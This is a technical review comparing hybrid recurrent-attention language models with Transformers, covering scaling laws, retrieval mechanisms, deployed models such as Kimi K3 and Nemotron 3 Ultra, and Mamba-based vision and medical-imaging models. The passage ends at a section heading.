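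When all five constants were fitted, the uncertainty was too large for a firm comparison. With both exponents fixed at 0.22 and the rest fitted, the hybrid's B was 83.7 (95% interval 80.2 to 87.1) and the Transformer's was 94.9 (88.7 to 102.0). These intervals do not overlap. The values of A, 70.1 and 71.8, were statistically indistinguishable.

A lower B means that the hybrid learns more from each token. If everything else were equal, the Transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8 times as many tokens, to reach the same data term. Loss falls slowly with data, and doubling the tokens reduces the data term by only 14%, so a large saving in tokens can correspond to a small difference in quality. The final losses of the 7B models were 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3, a difference of about 3% in perplexity.

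The fitted law predicts a token saving of 1.3 times for models with a billion parameters and 1.9 times at 70 billion. These projections are much less certain than the estimate of B. For a training run of 10²² operations, the law predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.14 in the hybrid's favour to 0.06 against it. The law predicted the losses of both 7B models to within 0.3%, but for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 it was off by 1.7%, nearly as much as the hybrid's projected advantage of 1.8%.

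### Why would recurrence help?

Merrill and colleagues connect the lead to their theorem that hybrids can solve problems that neither pure design can. In their account, predicting text consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare, which a model learns one at a time. When an architecture cannot represent a task exactly, the model has to approximate it with something like a large lookup table, which takes more examples. An architecture that can represent more tasks would then need less data, and its B would be lower.

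Merrill and colleagues' own experiments give this account weak support. Gated DeltaNet can track swaps because of its doubled erasing term, so a hybrid without that term should predict text worse. But it did slightly better at 760 million parameters (0.714 bits per byte against 0.717) and at a billion (0.667 against 0.669), and neither version was consistently better across the seven sizes. Mamba-2 hybrids did worse, as expected, but Mamba-2 also differs from Gated DeltaNet in other ways. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that some other property, such as more stable training, may be responsible.

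*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compares the probabilities that Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid gave to each token in the same prose, code and markup. On average, the hybrid gave content words, such as nouns and verbs, a probability about 3.9% higher than Olmo 3 did, and function words, such as "the" and "of", a probability 2.4% higher. The advantage almost vanished where the text repeated a long earlier sequence, and it was smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones. A model can predict both repeated text and closing brackets by looking back at a specific earlier token, which attention does well.

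Li and Merrill then built artificial tests, in which the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role or attribute and the Transformer was better at closing brackets. They suggest that the recurrent layers maintain a running record of what a text is about. In natural text, that fits the results for content words but not for pronouns, which also depend on who is under discussion and were among the words where the hybrid gained least.

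### Converting a trained Transformer

Training a large hybrid from scratch is expensive, and most existing large models are Transformers. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's method for turning a Transformer into a hybrid. The method selects the attention layers that are easiest to replace and uses their weights to initialise recurrent layers. A short training phase makes each new layer imitate the attention layer it replaced, and further training adjusts the whole model to predict text. Pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 36 trillion tokens, and converting it took fewer than 150 billion.

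Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced half the attention layers in Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The best 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 3.8 points higher on reasoning benchmarks than the original, but this is weak evidence about the architecture because conversion included new training on reasoning data. When they gave the original Transformer the same extra training, the hybrid came within about 1% of it, which is a better measure of how much performance was lost by changing the architecture.

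The hybrid needed about half as much memory as the Transformer and could serve about twice as many users at once. At 128,000 tokens of context, it generated text up to 2.3 times as fast. Its recurrent layers, called Gated KalmaNet, solve a small regression problem at each step by repeated approximation. Stopping the approximation early makes the model faster but slightly less accurate, and requires no retraining. On the 2025 AIME problems, the hybrid produced correct solutions up to 1.6 times as fast as the Transformer.

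Because conversion takes little compute, Chattopadhyay and colleagues could also compare recurrent layers inside otherwise identical hybrids. Gated KalmaNet did best on long reasoning tasks, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2. All three beat sliding-window attention by at least 5.5% on long-context benchmarks, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory as the recurrent states. This supports the view that Olmo Hybrid improved on long texts because recurrent layers replaced its sliding-window attention. The converted hybrids lost little quality, but they kept attention in half their layers, twice the share in Olmo Hybrid, and models with less attention may lose more.

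### Which layers do the retrieving?

If attention supplies the recall that recurrent layers lack, removing it from a trained hybrid should destroy that recall. Michalak and Abreu (*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, 2025) tested this on two RecurrentGemma models and on Jamba-Mini-1.6, a Mamba hybrid with attention in one of every eight layers. They set the output of every attention head to zero while the model wrote its answer. All three models then found none of the items hidden in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, even when the prompt repeated the whole text.

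With about 15% of its attention heads, Jamba still found nearly every item and lost only 6 points on MMLU. With no attention, it lost about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE, a set of basic language tests. This difference is consistent with NVIDIA's finding that pure Mamba models did poorly with MMLU's lettered answers.

Switching off attention puts a model in a condition that was absent from its training, so some of the damage may come from the disruption itself. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used a less disruptive test in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and its own instruction about which language to answer in. They then combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained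 the value from the context that supplied the KV cache, in the language specified in the other context.

The two memories' roles were just as distinct when Afendulev and colleagues kept only one of them. With the KV cache alone, the models retained 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items but followed the language instruction about 1% of the time. They could name the requested language when asked directly, but did not answer in it. With the recurrent state alone, they never looked up an item correctly but kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy at using the right language. They also tended to falsely recall words that fitted a list's theme, such as "sleep" after a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream".

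*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, September 2026) shows that the division is not absolute. It tested models on questions that require two lookups. For example, a story might state that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. The model has to find "Alice" before it can find "garden". Kale and colleagues copied the model's internal vector at the last token from one story into another, layer by layer, and checked which answer the model produced. In all twelve models tested, both Transformers and hybrids, an attention layer turned "Alice" into a place. In the four hybrids studied more closely, recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward to that attention layer.

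The next experiment examined the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, which can no longer get help from attention. It replaced their states with states from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. If the layers only passed on an answer that attention had already found, the swap should have made no difference. In four of seven hybrids, it raised the odds of "kitchen" by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Further tests showed that the layers were looking up Alice's name, not her position in the list.

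The effect is real but small. In normal operation it never changed the model's top answer, because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the swap changed the top answer in 22 percentage points more of the stories for Nemotron-H, but in only 1.4 points more for the weakest of the four. The layers could read places but, in most tests, not numbers. Earlier studies could easily have missed such an effect because they checked only whether the final answer was correct. RecurrentGemma-9B, one of Michalak and Abreu's models, was among the three hybrids in which Kale and colleagues found no effect.

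Architecture alone does not determine whether a hybrid model can retrieve information after its last attention layer. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 can, but the 12-billion-parameter hybrid that NVIDIA shrank to make it shows no sign of doing so.

### Using attention only when needed

A hybrid may not need to run attention for every token. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026), from Google Research and Carnegie Mellon University, introduced Oryx, a model that can switch between attention and a linear recurrence from one token to the next. The two modes share more than 90% of their weights, including those that produce keys and values, but each computes its own queries. During training, Oryx switches randomly between modes in blocks of 128 tokens, with three recurrent blocks for each attention block.

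Oryx matched a Transformer on retrieval with fewer than 10% of tokens in attention mode. It beat pure recurrent models by at least 8.6 points on retrieval from real text and at least 38.6 points on finding hidden items. Such a model still needs a rule for when to switch modes. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) proposes using attention only where the model is uncertain about the next token.

Oryx saves computation but not memory. It updates both the recurrent state and the KV cache at every token so that it can switch between recurrence and attention at any point, which means the cache grows as fast as a Transformer's. The largest version had 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, well short of the lengths at which reading a KV cache seriously slows generation.

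## What do the large deployed models show?

Companies have commercially deployed hybrids up to 400 times the size of Olmo Hybrid. These models prove that developers can train hybrids at that scale, and their scores show whether they compete with the best Transformers. It is much harder to tell what the recurrent layers contributed, because companies seldom train a second flagship that differs only in architecture.

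### Four large hybrids

All four models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token.

| Model | Developer | Parameters (used per token) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550B (55B) | Mamba-2 | Full attention |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | 397B (17B) | Gated DeltaNet | Full attention |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8T (104B) | Kimi Delta Attention, 69 of 93 | Full attention, 24 of 93 |
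| GLM-5.3-Flash | Zhipu AI | 320B (18B) | Kimi Delta Attention, 34 of 45 | Sparse attention, 11 of 45 |

Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash each accept about a million tokens. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Ultra extends the design of Nemotron 3 Super, which has 40 Mamba-2 layers and 8 attention layers. The counts for GLM-5.3-Flash come from Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. The journalist 李 found the same numbers in the model's configuration file, as reported in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026). Qwen3.5 very probably has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. Its forerunner Qwen3-Next had that layout, according to *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), and 李 describes a later Qwen model as continuing it.

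Training data can affect benchmark scores as much as architecture might. NVIDIA's researchers continued training an earlier model on 100 billion tokens, with and without synthetic questions modelled on the training sets of public benchmarks. The synthetic questions raised its GPQA score from 30.8 to 41.9. Nemotron 3 Ultra's base model scores 50.0 on GPQA, compared with 31.8 for DeepSeek's V3.2 base model, so data of this kind could explain more than half of the gap. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test, Nemotron scores lower than all four Transformers in NVIDIA's comparison.

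### The matched runs behind Kimi Delta Attention

The best evidence about these designs comes from smaller models. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 48 billion parameters each, 3 billion of them active for each token. The models had the same number of layers and heads and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with the same recipe. One was a Transformer with DeepSeek's latent attention in every layer. The other two were hybrids, one with Gated DeltaNet and the other with three layers of Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) for each attention layer.

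KDA changes how Gated DeltaNet forgets. Gated DeltaNet multiplies a head's whole state by one decay factor, while KDA has a separate factor for each dimension of the key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

αₜ is a list of 128 numbers between 0 and 1, and Diag(αₜ) multiplies each column of the state by the corresponding number. A column multiplied by 0.999 at every token keeps 37% of its content after a thousand tokens, while one multiplied by 0.9 loses nearly everything after a hundred. One head can therefore keep some associations for a long time while clearing room for new ones.

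| Test | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, pretrained | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K (school maths), pretrained | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (code), pretrained | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond, after instruction training | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
| AIME 2025, after instruction training | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| RULER, 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
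| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

After pretraining, the KDA hybrid beat the Transformer on 13 of 14 tests and tied on the other. After instruction training, it beat the Transformer on 10 of 12. The abstract's claim of a lead "with a sizeable margin across all evaluated tasks" is too strong, because many margins are under a point and the hybrid lost three of the eight long-context tests. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat the Transformer on only 8 of the 14 pretraining tests, so the kind of recurrent layer seems to matter.

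Moonshot's researchers invented KDA and ran these tests themselves, but in a related experiment they gave the Transformer the advantage in tuning. They trained models at five sizes, tuned the settings for the Transformer at each size, and reused them for the hybrid. The hybrid still reached a lower loss for the same amount of computation.

On competition maths, Moonshot's hybrid and its Transformer both started at about 21%, and the hybrid improved faster when Zhang and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning on maths problems. Olmo Hybrid, by contrast, fell far behind its Transformer on AIME after instruction training. A hybrid therefore need not lose its advantage in later training, but Moonshot's models and training recipe differ from Olmo's in too many ways to show why Olmo Hybrid lost its advantage.

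Position encoding explains all of Kimi Linear's average long-context lead over the Transformer. Kimi Linear's attention layers have no position encoding, and its recurrent layers keep track of token order. A version of the hybrid with the usual rotary encoding averaged 51.8, slightly below the Transformer's 52.2. Removing rotary encoding also helped Olmo Hybrid, but neither comparison included a Transformer without it.

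The amount of attention mattered too. Moonshot tested different layer mixes with computation held constant. The mix with attention in only one of 16 layers had a perplexity of 5.82 on held-out text, worse even than the Transformer's 5.77.

### From 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters

Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, calls Kimi K3 essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear. It keeps the ratio of three KDA layers to one attention layer, with an extra attention layer at the end, and also has no position encoding. Moonshot changed KDA's decay so that each step keeps at least exp(−5), or 0.7%, of what a channel holds. This lower bound lets the software process a prompt in blocks of 16 tokens on the chip's fast matrix units, so a million-token prompt takes 62,500 sequential state updates instead of a million.

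The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) says that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of Kimi K2, meaning that it gets more capability from the same amount of computation. Moonshot credits the combination of KDA, a sparser mixture of experts, better data and training recipes, and a new way for layers to read the output of earlier layers. The figure therefore does not isolate the effect of KDA, and the matched experiment at 48 billion parameters remains better evidence of how KDA affects quality.

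The memory saving is easier to work out. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each attention layer stores 1,152 bytes per token, so K3's 24 attention layers need 27,648 bytes per token. With attention in all 93 layers, the cache would take 107,136. The KDA layers add about 222 MiB for each text, whatever its length. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 28 GB, and an all-attention version would need 107 GB. Below about 2,900 tokens, K3 needs more memory than the all-attention version would, and that threshold roughly doubles if the server stores the KDA states with 32 bits per number, as vLLM does.

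The saving can't exceed 93/24, or about 3.9 times, however long the text is, because the attention layers' cache keeps growing. At a million tokens, K3's cache is still about 30 times as large as that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers. However, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a fifth of K3's size and stores its cache at lower precision.

In independent tests, K3 came close to the best closed models of July 2026. According to codepointer, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 57.1 on its index of overall capability, against 59.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 58.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next-best open model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. *GLM-5.3-Flash*, a page from Doubleword, which serves the model, lists that hybrid at 57 on the same index, although the model uses 18 billion parameters per token and GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion. Zhipu AI also changed the training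 data and the connections between layers, so the improvement can't be credited to KDA alone.

Moonshot's own results include some evidence that K3 can use long inputs. On AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents, Kimi's model card lists K3 at 74.7, GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.7 and Claude Fable 5 at 70.0. On BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 90.4 when it kept its whole history in a million-token window and 91.2 when the software condensed the history at 300,000 tokens. K3 thus performed well with a very long history, but keeping all of it didn't improve its score on this task.

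Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly do not publish their architectures, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol might also contain recurrent layers. K3's small deficit against these closed models therefore does not measure how a hybrid compares with a Transformer.

### Nemotron's throughput claims

NVIDIA reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra has 5.9 times the throughput of GLM-5.1, 4.8 times that of Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times that of Qwen3.5, with similar accuracy. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that the hardware generates for all users. Each request had an 8,000-token prompt and a 64,000-token answer, and all models ran on NVIDIA's GB200 hardware at 4-bit precision. These conditions suit a hybrid, because many long answers make a Transformer's KV cache large.

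NVIDIA served Nemotron with its own system, TRT-LLM, and the other three models with vLLM. Software alone can make a large difference to a hybrid's speed, as ReplaySSM's gains over vLLM showed. In July 2026, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) announced new code for managing recurrent states and KV caches together. That code mainly helps when requests share a prompt, so it might not have changed NVIDIA's result, but it suggests that vLLM's support for hybrids was still developing.

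Other differences between the models also affect their speed. Nemotron uses 55 billion parameters per token, more than GLM-5.1 (40 billion), Kimi K2.6 (32 billion) or Qwen3.5 (17 billion), which should make it slower. But its experts do less computation because they work on vectors compressed from 8,192 numbers to 2,048. It also drafts tokens ahead with two small prediction modules. NVIDIA tried each model with and without such drafting, where available, and used the faster result. GLM-5.1 may not use full attention, since its predecessor *GLM-5* already had sparse attention.

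Qwen3.5 is the most informative competitor because it is also a hybrid, so Nemotron's lead over it can't be an advantage of recurrence over attention. That lead is the smallest of the three, and it could come from the software, the mixture-of-experts design, Nemotron's smaller share of attention layers, or differences between Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet.

Dividing the ratios in NVIDIA's figures gives a comparison with all three models running in vLLM. Qwen3.5 was about 3.7 times as fast as GLM-5.1 and 3.0 times as fast as Kimi K2.6. If speed were inversely proportional to the number of parameters used per token, Qwen3.5's lower count would account for factors of 2.4 and 1.9. That leaves a factor of about 1.6 in both cases for its hybrid layers and every other difference. The estimate is crude, because generation speed also depends on memory traffic, but it is much smaller than the headline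 figure of 5.9.

The matched Kimi models give a cleaner measure of speed. Zhang and colleagues timed them with the same number of layers and heads. The KDA hybrid processed prompts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens about as fast as the Transformer, but it was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens and 2.9 times as fast at a million. With a million tokens of context, it generated text up to six times as fast. Reading a cache a quarter of the size can explain at most a fourfold gain, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the speed-up to the larger batches that the smaller cache allows.

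NVIDIA also reports long-context results. The base model scored 92.5 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, close to the 91.9 of DeepSeek's V3.2 base model, which has sparse attention. Its score fell to 86.2 at 256,000 tokens and 76.8 at a million. To prepare the model for long inputs, NVIDIA had trained it on a further 33 billion tokens, mostly in million-token sequences, and left out data resembling RULER. These scores are good evidence that a large Mamba-2 hybrid can retrieve items from very long texts, but they don't show how much the Mamba-2 layers contributed, since the attention layers can do the retrieving.

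During training, the loss rose sharply twice, after about 8 trillion and 16 trillion tokens. The researchers traced the first failure to low numerical precision in one step but never found the cause of the second. They went back to an earlier version, began lowering the learning rate sooner and ended training at 20 trillion tokens. Their account does not link the instability to Mamba-2, and without a matching Transformer there is no way to check whether it contributed.

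### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, built one of the first very large hybrids but later moved away from the design. 李 reports that the company first tried using only linear attention. A model of this kind with about 15 billion parameters came close to a Transformer, but larger versions had trouble retrieving details from long texts. MiniMax then restored full attention in one of every eight layers and used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention without Gated DeltaNet's erasing step, in the other seven.

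MiniMax ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before it committed to a hybrid design. The resulting model, MiniMax-01, came out in January 2025 with 456 billion parameters and accepted up to 4 million tokens of input. Its architect, Zhong Yiran, later described the hybrid design as a safety net.

A second weakness appeared as MiniMax scaled the design up further. The hybrid did worse than full attention on multi-hop reasoning, where a model must connect several facts or intermediate results. MiniMax's benchmarks had not revealed this. The team redesigned its tests and training methods, and in small experiments the hybrid caught up again. The company still chose full attention for its next model, M2, because it couldn't rule out other weaknesses that its tests had missed and might appear only at a larger scale.

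That is a reasonable argument for a company about to spend most of its research budget on one model, but it is weaker evidence against recurrence in general. The tests were internal, the multi-hop problem had a fix at small scale, and the recurrent layers were of an older kind than KDA. MiniMax-01 also had attention in only an eighth of its layers, half the share that Kimi K3 has. Fewer attention layers may give a model fewer chances to make several lookups in a row, which some answers require.

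MiniMax soon moved away from full attention because AI agents build up long histories of web pages, code and error messages, and processing them at each new step took too much computation. In June 2026 the company released M3, which selects the relevant parts of the context before running attention over them. MiniMax says that with a million tokens of context, M3 uses about a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token. DeepSeek has made similar changes without first turning to recurrence, adding sparse attention in V3.2 and compressing the cache in V4 and V4.1-Flash.

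Other developers have since combined the two approaches in one model. GLM-5.3-Flash pairs KDA with DeepSeek's sparse attention, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro also combines KDA with sparse attention. According to 李, Alibaba did the same in August 2026 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each sparse attention layer. In these models, the attention layers handle long-range lookups so the recurrent layers don't have to, but they attend to only part of the text. The models still need a KV cache that grows with the text.

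## Do the results carry over to images?

Photographs lack the natural reading order of text, and image models usually divide them into only a few hundred tokens, so computation that grows linearly with length matters less than it does for long documents. In vision, a state space model also has to outperform both attention and convolution, which combines each position with its neighbours and already uses computation that grows linearly with image size.

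### Turning an image into a sequence

Most vision models cut an image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector that serves as a token. Classification research usually uses images of 224 × 224 pixels, so patches of 16 × 16 pixels form a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 tokens. A Transformer can compare all of them directly, but a recurrent layer processes tokens in sequence, so its designers have to choose a scanning order, such as row by row from the top left.

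As in Path-X, this order separates neighbours, putting a patch 14 steps after the one directly above it. The output at each patch also depends only on earlier patches, so the bottom half of the picture can't affect the output for the top half. A model that writes text has to work this way because the later words don't exist yet, but a model that classifies a photograph has the whole image from the start. In *MambaOut*, Yu and Wang (2024) limited a vision Transformer's attention to earlier patches, and its accuracy fell.

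Early vision models based on Mamba dealt with this by scanning the image more than once. *Vision Mamba* (Vim, 2024) introduced a layer that reads the patches forwards and backwards and merges the results. *VMamba* (2024) uses four scans, which follow the rows and columns in both directions. Computation still grows linearly with the number of patches, but each layer runs several scans.

Both models beat well-known Transformers on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. According to figures Yu and Wang collected, Vim scored 80.5% and DeiT, a Transformer of similar size, 79.8%. A revised VMamba scored 82.5%, against 81.3% for a similar-sized Swin, a Transformer that computes attention only within small windows of the image. But DeiT and Swin date from 2021, and newer models that combine convolution with attention did better than all four. TransNeXt, for example, scored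 84.0% with 28 million parameters, slightly fewer than VMamba.

### Are images long enough?

In a small vision Transformer with D = 384, comparing tokens takes more arithmetic than the rest of a layer only above 6D = 2,304 tokens. With 196 patches, the comparisons add only about 8.5% to the other arithmetic, so a linear design can save little.

Other tasks use larger images. Yu and Wang calculated that standard inputs for object detection (800 × 1,280 pixels) and for labelling every pixel (512 × 2,048) contain about 4,000 patches each. At that length, comparing patches takes about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as the rest of the Transformer when D = 384, and slightly less than the rest when D = 768. A Transformer can also avoid the quadratic cost by computing attention within windows, as Swin does.

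### Taking the SSM out

Yu and Wang reasoned that Mamba suits long sequences that a model must process in order, and that classifying a small image requires neither a long sequence nor ordered processing. To test this, they built models called MambaOut from Mamba blocks with the SSM removed. The remaining block is an older design that combines a convolution over 7 × 7 patches with a gate that scales the convolution's output.

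The table compares models with 48 to 50 million parameters. COCO tests how well a model draws boxes around objects, and ADE20K tests how well the regions it labels overlap with the true ones. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Model | What mixes the patches | ImageNet | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaOut | Convolution | 84.1 | 47.4 | 49.5 |
| VMamba, revised | SSM and convolution | 83.6 | 48.7 | 50.6 |
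| LocalVMamba | SSM and convolution | 83.7 | 48.4 | 50.0 |
| Swin | Attention in windows | 83.0 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| TransNeXt | Convolution and attention | 84.7 | 51.1 | 52.2 |

MambaOut, which leaves out the SSM, classified images slightly better than the visual Mambas. At a smaller size it only matched LocalVMamba's 82.7% accuracy, but needed about a fifth less arithmetic. On detection and pixel labelling, the best visual Mambas beat MambaOut by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Yu and Wang concluded that SSMs may be worth exploring for longer inputs. TransNeXt scored highest on all three tasks, though it needed 45% more arithmetic than VMamba on COCO.

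VMamba and MambaOut differ in how they arrange their layers as well as in whether they use scans, so VMamba's lead on detection could come from its scans or from the rest of its design.

### Which parts of the block help?

In *Demystify Mamba in Vision*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) treated Mamba as linear attention with six changes and added each change on its own to a Swin model converted to linear attention. They tested the two effects of Mamba's step size separately, as an "input gate" (how much a patch writes to the state) and a "forget gate" (how much the old state decays).

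| Version of the linear attention model | ImageNet accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 77.6% | 1,152 |
| With input gate | 77.8% | 1,069 |
| With forget gate | 78.4% | 743 |
| With a learned shortcut from input to output | 77.8% | 1,066 |
| Without normalised weights, as in Mamba | 72.4% | 1,215 |
| With one head instead of several, as in Mamba | 73.5% | 1,540 |
| With Mamba's block layout in place of the attention part | 80.9% | 1,010 |

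The largest gain came from the block layout, which adds a convolution and a gate around the mixing operation and does not depend on recurrence. The forget gate gained 0.8 points but made the model a third slower, because the layer had to compute its state step by step. Two of Mamba's other design choices seriously hurt performance in this setting.

Han and colleagues suspected that the forget gate helps mainly by favouring nearby patches and by making the order of the patches matter. The gate's average value was about 0.2 in the early layers, so a patch's contribution falls to 4% after two steps. In deeper layers the average was 0.6 to 0.8, but even at 0.8 only about 4% remains after 14 steps, a full row of a 14 × 14 grid. Individual values vary, so some parts of the state will last longer, but the state still falls far short of retaining the whole image.

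A position encoding can provide the same two benefits without recurrence. Replacing the forget gate with a position encoding raised accuracy to between 80.0% and 81.7%, depending on the type of encoding, and the model ran at almost its original speed. Han and colleagues then combined position encodings with Mamba's block layout in a model called MILA. Its largest version scored 85.3% on ImageNet, 50.5 on COCO and 51.9 on ADE20K, compared with 83.9%, 49.2 and 51.0 for VMamba.

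MILA's cost also grows linearly with the number of patches, so the experiment supports linear cost in vision but weakens the case for a recurrent scan. It also partly answers Yu and Wang, because a model with no SSM beat VMamba on the long inputs too.

### Image length or pixel labels?

Detection and pixel labelling use more patches than classification and require an answer for each part of the image. Yu and Park (2026), in *Norm or Direction?*, separated these two factors with small versions of VMamba and MambaOut. They first kept the task the same and enlarged the images to 768 × 768 pixels, which gives about 11 times as many tokens, then trained both models further at that size.

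| Test | VMamba | MambaOut |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| ImageNet, 768 pixels | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| ADE20K, training only a new output module | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| ADE20K, training the whole model | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Pascal VOC pixel labelling, training the whole model | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Length alone made almost no difference, with VMamba going from 0.2 points behind to 0.1 ahead. It had a clearer lead when the models labelled pixels, but only if training adjusted the whole network.

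Yu and Park traced this to how the two models represent an image. MambaOut concentrates much of its evidence in a few patches with very large vectors, usually on the main object. VMamba spreads the evidence over many patches and stores it mostly in the direction of each vector. When they rescaled the vectors so that only their directions mattered, MambaOut's ADE20K score fell from 47.1 to 41.5, while VMamba's fell only to 47.5.

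The scan may not be responsible. VMamba's largest vectors tend to lie in the background, and that pattern remained after Yu and Park removed the scan and retrained the model. They acknowledge that they can't separate the SSM's effect from that of the surrounding architecture. VMamba's advantage at pixel labelling is real but modest, and its cause is still unknown.

### Medical scans

Three-dimensional medical scans seem a natural use for models whose computation grows linearly with input length, because adding depth multiplies the number of patches. U-Mamba added Mamba layers to a U-Net, the standard convolutional network for outlining organs and tumours, and reported better results than earlier networks.

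In *nnU-Net Revisited*, Isensee, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested that claim by comparing the network with the same network with its Mamba layers switched off, a control the original paper lacked. They trained every model from scratch on six public datasets, with five different splits into training and test data. The Dice score measures how well the predicted region overlaps the true one (100 is perfect). KiTS (kidney tumours) and AMOS (abdominal organs) were among the three datasets that best distinguished good methods from bad.

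| Network | Average Dice, six datasets | KiTS | AMOS | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba layers switched off | 87.1 | 86.0 | 89.0 | 24 hours | 12.0 GB |
| Mamba at the narrowest point | 87.1 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 24 hours | 12.4 GB |
| Mamba throughout the encoder | 86.6 | 86.3 | 88.4 | 47 hours | 24.9 GB |
| Ordinary U-Net, medium size | 87.1 | 86.8 | 88.8 | 12 hours | 9.1 GB |
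| Ordinary U-Net, large size | 87.6 | 88.2 | 89.4 | 35 hours | 22.7 GB |

The Mamba layers had no measurable benefit. Isensee and colleagues attribute the original gains to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and were present in U-Mamba's network but not in its baseline. The convolutional U-Nets also beat all four Transformer designs in the study, so beating a Transformer on this task does not show that a Mamba model is better than the strongest alternative. The datasets are small, with 30 to 1,251 cases each, and Isensee and colleagues suggest that Transformers might do better with more data or pretraining, which could also be true of Mamba.

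This is the cleanest removal experiment in vision because the only difference is whether the Mamba layers are active. But it tests only one design, so it can't rule out that another design would help.

### Operation counts and measured speed

Papers on vision models often report how many arithmetic operations a model performs, which can be a poor guide to its speed. In *SF-Mamba*, Yoshimura, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) timed many models on the same A100 accelerator, using 224-pixel images in batches of 128.

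| Model | What mixes the patches | Billions of operations | ImageNet accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Attention in windows | 4.5 | 81.3% | 2,863 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 4.5 | 82.1% | 3,990 |
| MambaOut-T | Convolution | 4.5 | 82.7% | 3,031 |
| VMamba-T | SSM and convolution | 4.9 | 82.6% | 1,684 |
| Spatial-Mamba-T | SSM and convolution | 4.5 | 83.5% | 1,430 |
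| FasterViT-0 | Convolution and attention | 3.3 | 82.1% | 5,651 |
| MambaVision-T | All three | 4.4 | 82.3% | 6,662 |

VMamba needs about 9% more arithmetic than Swin but processes 41% fewer images per second. Spatial-Mamba is more accurate than MambaOut but runs at less than half the speed. Its higher accuracy weakens the claim that an SSM can't help with classification.

Yoshimura and colleagues found two reasons for the slowness. Running several scans in parallel took 28% to 42% of the total time in Vim and VMamba, and rearranging the patches for them took another 5% to 8%, which operation counts don't include. Mamba's scanning code also assigns at least 32 processor threads to each sequence, and most of them do little work when a sequence has only 196 tokens.

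The paper's own model, SF-Mamba, reduces both inefficiencies. It scans in one direction only and adds an extra token at each end of the sequence. The last token summarizes the whole image, and the model moves it to the front before the next Mamba layer, so even the first patch can use information from the bottom of the picture. SF-Mamba also joins several images into one long sequence so that fewer threads are idle, and resets the state to zero at each boundary so that the images don't mix. Applying these changes to Vim nearly doubled its speed, from 1,079 to 2,022 images per second, and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points.

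### Does Mamba make MambaVision fast?

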